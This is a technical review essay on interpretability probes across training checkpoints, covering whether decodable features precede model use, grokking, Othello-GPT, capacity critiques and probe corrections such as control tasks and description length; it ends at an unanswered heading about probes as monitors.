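The features are directions that groups of tokens share in the output matrix. At steps 256 and 512, the gap was largest in the slowest run and smallest in the fastest. In the slowest run, applying the step-512 output matrix to the step-256 states also reduced their loss by 0.91 nats, and this improvement remained after the rotation. In the fastest run, no other checkpoint's matrix gave a lower loss than the model's own.

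This is the best evidence that the output matrix's learning rate affects when the gap closes. But each setting was run only once, and the probe predicted which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to. These small models may not have the same bottleneck when they learn agreement. The output matrix also makes up about 42% of their parameters, compared with 10% in Pythia-1B.

Changing its learning rate affects the other layers too. The gradient that reaches the hidden state is:

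∂loss/∂*h* = Σ (*p*ᵥ − *y*ᵥ) *w*ᵥ

The sum runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary, where *p*ᵥ is the probability the model gives the token, *y*ᵥ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and *w*ᵥ is the token's row of the output matrix. An output matrix that learns quickly therefore gives the layers below a more useful training signal, and part of the effect may come from better hidden states.

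An output matrix that learns late can explain only temporary gaps, but some gaps remain at the end of training, after 143,000 steps. A probe on Pythia-6.9B still gets 100% on the relative clauses, while the model gets 75%. When He and colleagues asked which of two numbers is smaller, the probe got 100% and the model got 45%. However, this probe already scored 86% at step 0, probably because it could learn a value for each number's token.

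### Why a feature rarely develops on its own

The gradient also limits how far a feature can develop before the output uses it. Consider a network with just two weights:

*y* = *awx*

The weight *w* determines how strongly the hidden layer represents the input *x*, and *a* determines how strongly the output depends on that representation. For any loss *L* that depends on the weights only through their product *p* = *aw*, training by gradient descent in very small steps gives:

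d*a*/d*t* = −*w* *L*′(*p*) and d*w*/d*t* = −*a* *L*′(*p*)

Multiplying the first equation by 2*a* and the second by 2*w* gives the rates at which the squares change:

d(*a*²)/d*t* = −2*aw* *L*′(*p*) = d(*w*²)/d*t*

The two squares change at the same rate, so *a*² − *w*² stays constant during training. If *a* starts at 0.01 and *w* at 0.02, the difference is −0.0003. By the time *w* has grown to 1, *a* must be 0.99985. A feature that only one output weight uses can't grow much larger than that weight if both start small.

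This changes only slightly if the output weight learns more slowly. If *a* learns at *m* times the rate of *w*, the constant becomes *a*²/*m* − *w*². With *m* = 0.25 and a start near zero, *a* still grows along with the feature, but only to half the size of *w*.

The result assumes that the weights start small. If *w* starts at 1 and *a* at 0.01, the feature is already large while the output barely uses it. Probes sometimes succeed at step 0 because a random network can start in this state, but in those cases training didn't create the feature.

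### A short gap needs no further explanation

A probe can decode a feature while the feature is still small. Suppose the hidden state is *wz* plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Once *w* reaches 0.2, a probe can identify *z* about 98% of the time. But if the output still has its fixed preference of 0.5, *aw* must exceed 0.5 before the model favours the right verb for both kinds of subject. If *a* and *w* are equal, each has to reach about 0.71.

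If both weights start at 0.01 and the squared-error loss is lowest at *aw* = 1, then *w* reaches 0.2 at time 3.0 and 0.71 at time 4.6, in the units of the equations above. The output therefore needs about 1.5 times as much training as the probe, even though the feature and the output weight grow together and the output uses the feature throughout.

Pythia-1B's gap on the simple prompts lasts longer than this. The probe reaches 97% by step 512, but the output is still at 80% at step 1,000 and gets every prompt right only by step 2,000, so it needs at least about twice as much training as the probe. The toy network can also produce a delay of this size. If its noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 0.1, the output needs about 2.6 times as much training as the probe. An ordinary fixed preference could therefore account for much of the gap on these prompts, even if the output matrix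 learned as fast as everything else. It can't account for the gap on relative clauses, which lasts well beyond step 2,000.

### Other predictions can train the feature

For a much longer gap, a feature that develops during training needs some other use. Add a second output to the network that relies on the same feature but matters only 1% as much to the loss:

loss = ½(*a*₁*w* − 1)² + 0.01 × ½(*a*₂*w* − 1)²

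Now the constant is *w*² − *a*₁² − *a*₂², so *a*₁ can balance the growth of *w* while *a*₂ stays small. If all three weights start at 0.01, the rarer output has reached only about 3% of its target when the common one reaches 90%, and it takes roughly 14 times as long as the common one to get halfway. A probe would find the feature early in training, but a researcher who tested only the rarer output would conclude that the model hadn't started using it.

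Information that "keys" is plural helps a language model choose between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". It also helps the model predict a verb that comes straight after the noun, or the pronoun "they" in a later sentence. Learning these other predictions could easily produce a number feature in the early layers before the model learns to carry it past "to the cabinet".

But this can't directly explain what He and colleagues found, because they probed the final hidden state at the last token. Only the output matrix takes that state as input, so any other use of the representation would have to be in predicting other next words, such as "were" and "have". Researchers could check this by changing the subject from singular to plural at step 512 and measuring whether "were" becomes more likely relative to "was".

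Du, Hu and Lee showed in 2018 that similar constants exist in larger networks with linear or ReLU units. Language models don't satisfy their assumptions exactly. Pythia's optimiser, Adam, scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, which helps weights with small gradients catch up. Weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step, also disturbs the balance. The toy network shows that another use can produce a long lead, but testing whether this happens in a language model would require removing the other predictions from its training data and checking whether the feature still appears.

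### A memorised solution can hide a general one

Sometimes one part of a network computes the right answer, but another part has more influence on the output. The best-studied example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and switches to a general rule late in training.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. It saw 30% of the possible pairs. They then worked out how the finished network gets its answers:

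1. It turns each number *n* into an angle, 2π*kn*/113, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of *a* and *b* to get those of the angle for *a* + *b*.
3. It scores every possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which equals 1 only for the correct one.

With a single value of *k*, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The best wrong answer differs from one value to the next, so the sum separates the right answer from the wrong ones more clearly.

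Interventions support this account. Nanda and colleagues removed ten directions, a sine and a cosine direction for each of the five values, from the activations that feed the output. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers (4.73). When they kept only those ten directions, the loss fell by half.

They used the same five frequencies to follow the method through training. The last column shows the loss on the *training* pairs after removing those frequencies from the logits:

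| Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on new pairs | Training loss without the five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off |

The network first memorises the training pairs. From epoch 1,400 it relies increasingly on the general method for those pairs, so removing the frequencies does more and more damage. But its accuracy on new pairs doesn't improve until thousands of epochs later. The network uses the representation throughout this period, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy on new pairs would date the start of use far too late.

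The memorised solution hides the general one because it also produces logits for pairs outside the training data. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes these logits as noise that badly hampers the general solution. The largest of 112 random wrong logits is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the general solution has to raise the correct answer's logit above that to get a new pair right. This can happen if the general solution gets stronger or the noise shrinks.

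Nanda and colleagues suggest that the general method solves the task with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes the memorised solution. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. With enough training data, the gap in performance between training pairs and new pairs disappeared.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this idea into a theory about two families of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. According to Barez and colleagues, the theory correctly predicted two new effects. In *ungrokking*, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. In *semi-grokking*, a network improves late but only partially. Predicting these effects supports the theory more strongly than explaining known results would.

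*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also describes a mismatch between the layers, but in the opposite direction to the one He and colleagues propose, so neither part of a network always learns first. It argues that the output layer learns quickly during grokking and fits the training data before the representation is good enough to generalise. In a network that composes permutations, the representation improved steadily before accuracy on new examples did.

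Grokking is an imperfect analogy for language-model pretraining. Pythia goes through the standard version of its data only about once, so it has much less chance to memorise each example than a small network that sees the same pairs thousands of times. Simple rules could still play a role similar to memorisation's. For example, if agreement with the nearest noun explains Pythia's 22% on relative clauses, this rule was stronger at step 512 than the correct one, which the model might already have been computing.

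Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network. They could measure progress at earlier checkpoints only because they knew what to look for, and they acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the improvement will come.

### Accuracy can hide progress without a competitor

Even when there is nothing to memorise, a network can make steady progress that its accuracy doesn't show. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied a task in which the input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of a few of them. The network has to learn which ones matter. If three do, knowing two of them doesn't help predict the label, because it could still be +1 or −1 depending on the third.

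The networks saw fresh examples at every step, so memorisation played no part. Accuracy still stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. If training had been searching at random, some networks would have succeeded unusually early, but none did in a million runs. The largest change in any weight since the start of training also grew steadily during the plateau.

Barak and colleagues explain this with an idealised network. It divides the inputs into three blocks, each containing one relevant input, takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums together. All weights start at 1. On average, training changes only the three relevant weights, and they all have the same value *u*:

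d*u*/d*t* = *u*²

The solution is *u* = 1/(1 − *t*), so growth speeds up as the weights get larger. Barak and colleagues don't work through a numerical example, but their equations make one easy to calculate. Suppose that each block has 100 irrelevant inputs. Their sum acts as noise with a standard deviation of 10, which gives these approximate values:

| Time | Relevant weight *u* | Relevant input decoded from its block's sum | Accuracy of the output |
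|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 54% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 58% | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 69% | 52.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 84% | 65.9% |
| 0.967 | 30 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

At time 0.8, a probe could identify each relevant input 69% of the time, but the output would still be close to chance because it depends on all three inputs at once. Barak and colleagues prove that as the number of inputs grows, nearly all of the training time passes before the error falls below 49%.

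The output depends on the relevant weights from the beginning, so here too the model uses them before its accuracy improves. Something similar may happen whenever a language model must combine several pieces of information to answer correctly.

### Giving the network the right structure early

If a network generalises late because its representation forms slowly, supplying the right structure should make it generalise sooner. Howe tested this on addition modulo 97 in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026). Howe added a second loss that pulls together the hidden states of examples in the same group and pushes apart those of examples in different groups. Like the second output in the toy network, this loss is connected to the hidden state by its own weights, so it can train features without going through the output matrix.

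Howe compared three ways of grouping the examples, and counted a run as successful if it reached 95% accuracy on new pairs within 50,000 epochs:

| Groups | Successful runs | Median epoch |
|---|---|---|
| No added loss | 10 of 10 | 19,950 |
| Same sum, *a* + *b* | 22 of 30 | 24,400 to 33,325, depending on strength |
| Same difference, *a* − *b* | 14 of 15 | 25,200 |
| Random | 0 of 20 | None succeeded |

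The random groups are the same size as the true ones, so the failures depend on what the groups contain. A network can satisfy the loss for random groups only by memorising which group each example belongs to. Grouping by difference, which requires the same sines and cosines as addition, did little harm. Howe concludes that the delay in grokking is the time it takes to form the right features.

The experiment shows convincingly that training the wrong features can prevent generalisation, but it is much weaker evidence that supplying the right ones removes the delay. Networks trained with the correct groups succeeded less often than those with no added loss, and their median time to generalise was longer at every strength of the added loss. At the highest strength, six of ten runs were faster than the ordinary run with the same seed, one of them by a factor of 2.75, but that split could easily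 be chance.

Holding down the overall size of the weights helped far more. When Howe did this, without adding any information about the task, networks generalised a median of 8.6 times faster. This fits the idea that a memorised solution with large weights was delaying generalisation, although smaller weights might also help the right features form sooner.

Howe also reports that the structure formed before generalisation in all 95 runs, but only 51 generalised, so the order can be observed only in those 51. The study is a preprint by a single author, and all of its networks have one layer.

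### Later training can use what is already there

A model can also start using an old representation for a new purpose. Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested this with invented facts in their October preprint, *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took a relation that a model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on the labels for some of the places, without explaining the rule, and asked about others. A model that has learned that Paris goes with "crab" can label Munich correctly only by using something the two cities share.

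They did this for 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how well a linear probe could predict the original answer from the model's activations at the place name. In each model, the correlation across relations between the probe's score and the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new subjects was between 0.87 and 0.92. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they accounted for how well the model could recall the original answers, the number of answers and examples, and how often the subjects appeared in pretraining text.

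The labels were arbitrary, so the model couldn't have used the continent to choose "crab" before it was fine-tuned. The representation was therefore decodable before the model used it this way. The model may already have used it for other tasks, though, because it could already complete "Paris is located in" with "Europe".

The correlation alone doesn't show that fine-tuning relies on the directions the probe found, because some categories may be easier for any method to learn. The probe and the fine-tuned model solve almost the same problem, since both learn categories from some of the subjects and apply them to others. The fine-tuned models' mistakes are better evidence. When Mehri and Schütze translated a model's wrong label back into the original answer, that answer was more often among the probe's top answers than among those of the model before fine-tuning. So the fine-tuned models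 and the probes seem to rely on similar information, but only an intervention could show that the models use the same directions.

### One fact, several kinds of question

During pretraining, a model can sometimes use a fact to answer one kind of question but not another. In the June 2026 preprint *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false judgments. They counted a fact as available in a format when the model's average probability for the correct answer, adjusted for chance, exceeded 0.6.

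If every format draws on the same stored fact, a fact that is available in one format should also be available in any other that the model can handle. Facts failed to carry over in this way in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, and in 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. They carried over more often when they were first available in a format that requires producing the answer (40–90%) than in one that requires recognising it (3–42%). These ranges exclude the true-or-false format, which the models learned late.

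This is weak evidence that models store a fact first and learn to use it in other formats later, because the test is very strict. Elhelo and colleagues considered a model able to handle a format once it got 25% of the facts right. At that checkpoint, up to three quarters of the facts could still be missing, and each would count as a failure even if it appeared at the next checkpoint. The 47.9% shows that facts don't all become available at once, but it doesn't show how long the delays are.

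Elhelo and colleagues offer a different explanation. They searched trained models for small sets of attention heads and neurons that matter for one fact in one format. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting such a set for the official language of a country reduced accuracy in that format by 29–89%, but never by more than 8% in other formats or for other facts. They conclude that models store the same fact separately for different tasks. If so, the model doesn't use the old representation for a new format and has to learn the fact again.

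The toy network with two outputs suggests another possibility, that the fact itself may be stored only once even if the search used by Elhelo and colleagues finds separate parts for different formats. Both outputs depend on the shared feature *w*, but each also has its own weight, *a*₁ or *a*₂. Deleting *a*₂ harms only one output, while deleting *w* harms both. Because the search penalises damage to other formats, it would find *a*₂ and avoid *w*.

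Researchers could separate these accounts with a training experiment. They would take the checkpoint at which a fact first becomes available in one format, freeze the layers that appear to store it, and train only the rest of the model. If the fact then becomes available in a second format about as early as it does in ordinary training, the model didn't need to store it again in the frozen layers. To rule out a new copy in the trained layers, they would also have to erase the fact from the frozen layers' output and check that it is no longer available in the second format.

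## Does probe accuracy track capacity instead of a learned mechanism?

Fadnavis and colleagues found that a date probe works on untrained Pythia-1.4B. They concluded that probe accuracy reflects a network's capacity, not whether it has learned a mechanism. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A probe can predict dates from the network's activations at step 0.
2. The mechanism for working with dates appears only later in training.
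3. So a probe can succeed without the mechanism.
4. So probe accuracy reflects capacity and not learning.

One high probe score at step 0 is enough to show that a probe can succeed without a learned mechanism, because an untrained network hasn't learned anything. This conclusion doesn't depend on the DAS ablation result. The paper reports that the ablation's effect emerges as Pythia trains, but gives no numbers for it.

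Line 4 doesn't follow. Probes can succeed for different reasons at different checkpoints, so the score at step 0 doesn't explain why a probe succeeds at step 143,000.

Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 dimensions throughout training, so the number of dimensions can't explain a change in a probe's score. The date probe left 4.4% of the variance unexplained at step 0 and 0.2% at the end of training. This improvement must come from changes in the model's weights, but those changes may have nothing to do with dates. For instance, if activations grow during training, a fixed penalty on the probe's weights restricts the probe less.

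### Three meanings of "capacity"

"Capacity" could mean the probe's flexibility. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes the extreme case, in which a powerful probe extracts a game's moves from the activations and works out the board by itself. The date probe was linear, so it couldn't have done anything this elaborate, but it could still have memorised a separate value for each token, which may be enough to predict the dates accurately.

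"Capacity" could also mean the number of dimensions, as the phrase "dimensional capacity" suggests. But if the date probe succeeds by recovering the month, most of the 2,048 dimensions are unnecessary, because a linear probe can tell twelve vectors apart with far fewer.

"Capacity" could also mean the network's ability to carry information that is already in the input. In that case, the probe's score at step 0 depends mainly on how easy it is to get the label from the prompt.

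### Geometric constraints in design sketches

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, provide data that can help show whether probe accuracy tracks capacity or a learned mechanism. They wrote out engineering sketches, made of lines, circles and other elements, as text with coordinates. They then ran the text through eight pretrained language models and an untrained copy of each.

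Their probes had two targets. The local one was the relation between a pair of elements, such as parallel, tangent or none, with eight options in all. The global one was whether the sketch as a whole has too few constraints, too many or exactly enough. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class:

| Classifier | Local relation | Global status |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.125 | 0.333 |
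| Linear, on the sketch's raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Boosted decision trees, on the raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe, untrained models | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Linear probe, pretrained models | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |
| Gain from pretraining | 0.174–0.220 | 0.041–0.051 |

For the global target, the capacity argument is nearly right. An untrained model already gets most of the final score of 0.73, so a researcher who saw only that score would greatly overestimate the effect of pretraining. For the local target, pretraining adds about four times as much. The local probes had more room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference, since pretraining closed 37–43% of the distance between the untrained score and a perfect one for the local target, compared with 13–16% for the global target.

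Still, the untrained models' scores of 0.475 to 0.546 are high, given that guessing gives 0.125. More than half of the gain from pretraining also depends on the order in which the text lists the elements. When Liang and colleagues shuffled that order, the pretrained models' local scores fell by 0.107 to 0.129, to only 0.059 to 0.100 above the untrained models' scores on unshuffled text. They tested one random initialisation per model, at the layer where the pretrained model did best, so the untrained models might have scored higher at another layer.

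The probes' flexibility explains little here. With shuffled labels, scores fell to about the level of guessing. The number of dimensions doesn't seem to explain much either. Liang and colleagues don't discuss it, but their untrained Qwen2.5 models range from 896 to 3,584 dimensions:

| Untrained model | Dimensions | Local relation | Global status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 0.489 | 0.676 |
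| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.483 | 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 0.475 | 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.516 | 0.686 |

Having four times as many dimensions makes almost no difference to probe accuracy. The models also differ in depth, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, and a much narrower network would presumably do worse. But the results fit the third meaning of capacity best. Boosted trees can recover the answers from the raw numbers, and random layers evidently make a good part of that information available to a linear probe.

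### Othello boards

A stronger test of the capacity argument needs a target that is hard to decode from an untrained network, such as the position of the pieces in Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it encloses in a line. Knowing the colour of a disc therefore requires following the flips through the whole game.

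*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves such as "E3, D3, C4". The training data contained no boards or rules. The same researchers report in The Gradient that the trained network makes an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained one (*Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*).

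The researchers then trained non-linear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes misclassified about 26% of squares with an untrained network and 1.7% with the trained one.

The 26% error rate is roughly what a probe would get if it identified the occupied squares but guessed their colours. On average over a game, about 34 of the 64 squares are occupied, and guessing would get half of them wrong, or 27% of the board. The occupied squares are just the four starting squares and those in the list of moves, so a random network can easily preserve this information, and training adds the information about colour.

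*Linear* probes on the trained network did badly at first, with an error rate of 20.4%. It turned out that the labels were the problem. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then:

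colour = *m* × *t* (+1 for black, −1 for white)

A linear probe can't multiply two variables, so it can't recover a disc's colour even if the network encodes both *m* and *t* perfectly. With labels for "mine", "yours" and "empty", the linear probes in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reached 90.8% accuracy at the first layer and 99.5% in later layers. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report up to 99% accuracy with a method they call unsupervised grounding. They also found that the models had learned similar board features.

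Othello-GPT also uses its representation of the board. The original researchers edited the activations until the probe detected a flipped disc, then compared the network's next moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged more than 2.5 errors per position without the edit and about 0.1 with it. The edits worked even for boards that no real game could produce. *Emergent Linear Representations* later controlled the network's moves by adding vectors along the linear probe's directions.

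So for Othello, the high probe score accompanies a learned representation that the network uses. These studies don't show whether the high score or the network's use of the representation came first, because they compared trained networks with untrained ones and didn't follow them through training.

Researchers have followed some targets with low baselines through training. Subject-number probes on Pythia start near 50% and exceed 90% by step 512. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides another example, using pairs of sentences in which one or two words change whether an action is moral, such as freeing an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner for a gift. The pairs follow four patterns, and the probe was tested on a pattern missing from its training data. On OLMo-2 1B, its accuracy rose from 55% at step 0 to 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% by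 step 9,000. The probe and the number of dimensions stayed the same throughout.

A classifier given only the set of words in each sentence was about 60% accurate. Reblitz-Richardson therefore concludes that the model combines the words to judge the action. This conclusion may be too strong, because "innocent" and "protect" are pleasant words while "guilty" and "humiliate" are not. A model that had only learned to group pleasant words together could pass this test without combining anything. But that model would still have learned something, which refutes the general claim that probe accuracy reflects only capacity.

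### What the usual corrections remove

Researchers have proposed several ways to separate what a network has learned from what a probe can do by itself. Suppose a probe must predict whether a noun is plural, and the data consist of 1,000 sentences containing 100 different nouns, each of which occurs in both the training and test sentences.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one controls for the probe accuracy that the architecture and random weights can provide. In this experiment, probes on both networks might score close to 100%, since a probe can memorise whether each noun is singular or plural. The comparison would then show that the experiment can't detect learning, but it wouldn't show that the network has learned nothing.

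An input-only classifier controls for what can be decoded from the prompt without any network, but how much it accounts for depends on the classifier. In the sketch study, a linear classifier on the raw numbers scored 0.372 on local relations, so the pretrained models seem to add more than 0.3. Boosted trees scored 0.697, so the models seem to add almost nothing. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions. The activations are computed from the input and can't contain more information about the label than the input does, so a powerful enough classifier with enough data will always match the network. Training can still make the information easier to extract. To measure that, researchers should use equally simple classifiers on the input and the activations.

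*Control tasks*, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, measure how much a probe can memorise. Each noun gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. A probe that memorises the label for "keys" in training will therefore also get "keys" right in the test, which wouldn't be true if the labels of individual sentences were shuffled. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task *selectivity*. When they tagged parts of speech using ELMo, an LSTM language model, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer both got about 97% right. But selectivity was 26 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the one with a hidden layer, so much of the latter's score could have come from memory.

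A control task for the date probe would move each month to a random place on the yearly circle. If the probe at step 0 only recovers the month, it should do about as well with the months shuffled as with them in order. Shuffling might make no difference on the trained model either, because twelve months are so easy to memorise. Selectivity would then be close to zero both at step 0 and after training, and the experiment would need to hold out whole months.

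*Description length*, which Voita and Titov applied to probes in 2020, is the idea behind the codelengths that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured in BERT. It takes into account how much data a probe needs. In one version, the sender transmits a first block of *n* labels without any help from the probe. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue to the end:

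codelength = *n* log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *P*(labels of next block | probe trained on earlier blocks)

*K* is the number of possible labels. In the noun example, a probe on an untrained network can't predict the label of a noun it hasn't seen, so each of the 100 nouns adds about one bit to the codelength when it first appears. A trained network might store the grammatical number of every noun along the same direction. If the probe finds that direction after ten nouns, the total is closer to ten bits than to 100. Both probes may reach perfect accuracy, but their codelengths differ by about a factor of ten. This correction would probably be the most useful one for step-0 results like the date probe's, since it detects a learned grouping even when accuracy can't.

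### A baseline from a different world

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, use causal mediation to isolate what a language model learned from its data. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each text gives the starting grid, the final grid and the list of actions, but omits the grids in between, which the probe has to predict.

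The probe itself is trained on the hidden grids, so its accuracy mixes what the model knows with what the probe has just learned. To separate them, Jin and Rinard imagine a second language with the same actions but different meanings. In a simple version, "turn right" and "turn left" swap meanings. Write acc(*A*, *B*) for the accuracy when the model's training text comes from language *A* and the probe's labels come from language *B*. With *M* for the real language and *M*′ for the alternative, the contribution of the model's training is:

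acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M*′, *M*)

Measuring this directly would require training a second model on *M*′. Jin and Rinard instead keep the model and change only the probe's labels, which gives acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M*, *M*′). They prove that a positive result is enough if the alternative language meets two conditions:

- acc(*M*′, *M*′) ≥ acc(*M*, *M*)
- acc(*M*, *M*′) ≥ acc(*M*′, *M*)

If acc(*M*, *M*) is larger than acc(*M*, *M*′), it is also larger than acc(*M*′, *M*) by the second condition, so the contribution is positive. The first condition gives the same result with the two languages exchanged. In the example with swapped turns, both conditions should hold because the languages are mirror images. In general, a researcher has to argue that they hold or train the second model.

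Jin and Rinard report that their model did learn the hidden states and that its representations generalised to new sequences of actions. But few real properties allow this test. Jin and Rinard point out that it is hard to say what English text would look like in a world where "dog" was an adverb.

The word "mediation" can also mislead here. In this method, the model's representation carries an effect from the training data to the *probe's accuracy*, whereas ablation and patching experiments test whether a representation carries an effect from the prompt to the *model's output*. A model could pass Jin and Rinard's test without ever using the hidden grids. All the other corrections have the same limitation, since they can show that training improved a representation but not that the model uses it.

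Liang and colleagues' language models may be an example. When asked to name the relation between two elements, the models scored only 0.028 to 0.344, far below the probes. Adjusting for their preferences among the answer words raised this to at most 0.380. Adding the average difference between two classes to the activations didn't reliably change the answers. Restoring the original activation of a corrupted element did work, but Liang and colleagues measured the effect on the *probe's* prediction. Because the probe reads that element's activation, this is weak evidence of what the model does with it. Light fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs raised three of the models' scores to between 0.637 and 0.699, but it could have either connected an existing representation to the output or created a new one.

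### Fragility

Once a probe is right nearly every time, its accuracy can't show further change. On OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson's probe for telling morally loaded words such as "betrayed" from neutral ones such as "greeted" reached about 94% accuracy by step 4,000 and stayed there until the last checkpoint, step 36,000. So Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the test activations and increased it until accuracy fell below 60%. That noise level is the *critical noise*, and a representation with a low critical noise is called fragile.

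A simplified case shows what this measures. Suppose every activation lies at a distance *m* from the probe's boundary, on the correct side, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each direction. Then:

accuracy = Φ(*m*/σ)

With noise of standard deviation σ, a probe's accuracy is Φ(*m*/σ), where *m* is the margin and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy falls to 60% when *m*/σ is about 0.25, so the critical noise is roughly four times the margin. Two probes with 100% accuracy can therefore have very different critical noise if one separates the classes more widely.

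Averaged over the model's 16 layers, critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy hardly changed. Most of this drop reflects a change in the scale of the activations rather than a more fragile representation. If every activation shrinks to a quarter of its length, the margin and the critical noise shrink to a quarter too, even though the classes are as well separated as before. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations at each layer and checkpoint to a standard size, critical noise rose only slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0.

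Late layers had seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but the same rescaling correction reduced the ratio to about 2.

The rescaled measure is safer for any study of checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson still recommends the raw measure for comparing checkpoints at a single layer, arguing that the scale is then fixed. But in the study's own data, raw critical noise fell in the early, middle and late layers while the rescaled average stayed flat, which suggests that the scale within layers changed during training.

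One result narrowly survives the correction. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned an early checkpoint on moral tales, on bare statements like "Stealing is wrong", or on a non-moral text by Darwin. Afterward, probe accuracy was 74% to 75% in all three cases. After correcting for scale with a more precise estimate, critical noise was 1.37 for the bare statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other texts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the tales and the statements runs from 0.01 to 0.91. Reblitz-Richardson leaves a version with several seeds to future work, so it isn't clear whether another training run would give the same order.

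Fragility can therefore show differences that accuracy misses, but so far there is little evidence that it reveals much learning after accuracy levels off. Like the other probe measures, it doesn't test whether the model uses the representation, since noise that breaks the probe may leave the model's output unchanged.

### Vectors that steer without being decodable

The worry so far has been that a probe finds information the model doesn't use, but *function vectors* seem to show the opposite. To make one for antonyms, a researcher averages a model's activations over prompts with worked examples ("hot: cold, big: small") and subtracts the average over prompts without them. Adding the result to the residual stream can make the model give antonyms without examples.

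Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 such tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf decoded the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to the intermediate layers. The logit lens needs no training, so probe flexibility isn't an issue. Nadaf counted decoding as successful if the right token was among the top ten on more than 10% of examples at some layer, and steering as successful if it gave more than 10% accuracy.

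Steering and decoding either both succeeded or both failed in most of the 72 combinations of task and model. Steering alone succeeded in 10, and decoding alone succeeded in three, all with Mistral models. The "universal" pattern described in the abstract is a weaker finding, that steering accuracy was at least as high as decoding accuracy for every task and model.

A small non-linear probe could decode the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, so in those cases the output matrix had been the wrong decoder for that layer. When the task was to name an object's colour, probes put the right colour in their top ten more than 82% of the time, but they did this by learning which colours are common, and a control task ruled these results out.

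The other five cases have a plausible explanation. Nadaf looked for the answer in activations from prompts *without* the function vector, then measured whether the model gave the answer *with* it. The vector comes from worked examples, so it may specify the task, and the model can then work out the answer in later layers. Nadaf's results support this. The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while answers became decodable only in layers 28 to 32. When Nadaf applied the output matrix to the vectors themselves, the top tokens were incoherent, as we would expect if the vectors encode a task such as "give the opposite" rather than an answer such as "cold".

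These results show that a decoder's failure is weak evidence that a representation is absent, especially when the decoder tests for the answer but the model is using an instruction. Because the models were already fully trained, the results don't show that a model can use a representation earlier in training than a probe can decode it.

### Should anyone rely on probes as monitors?

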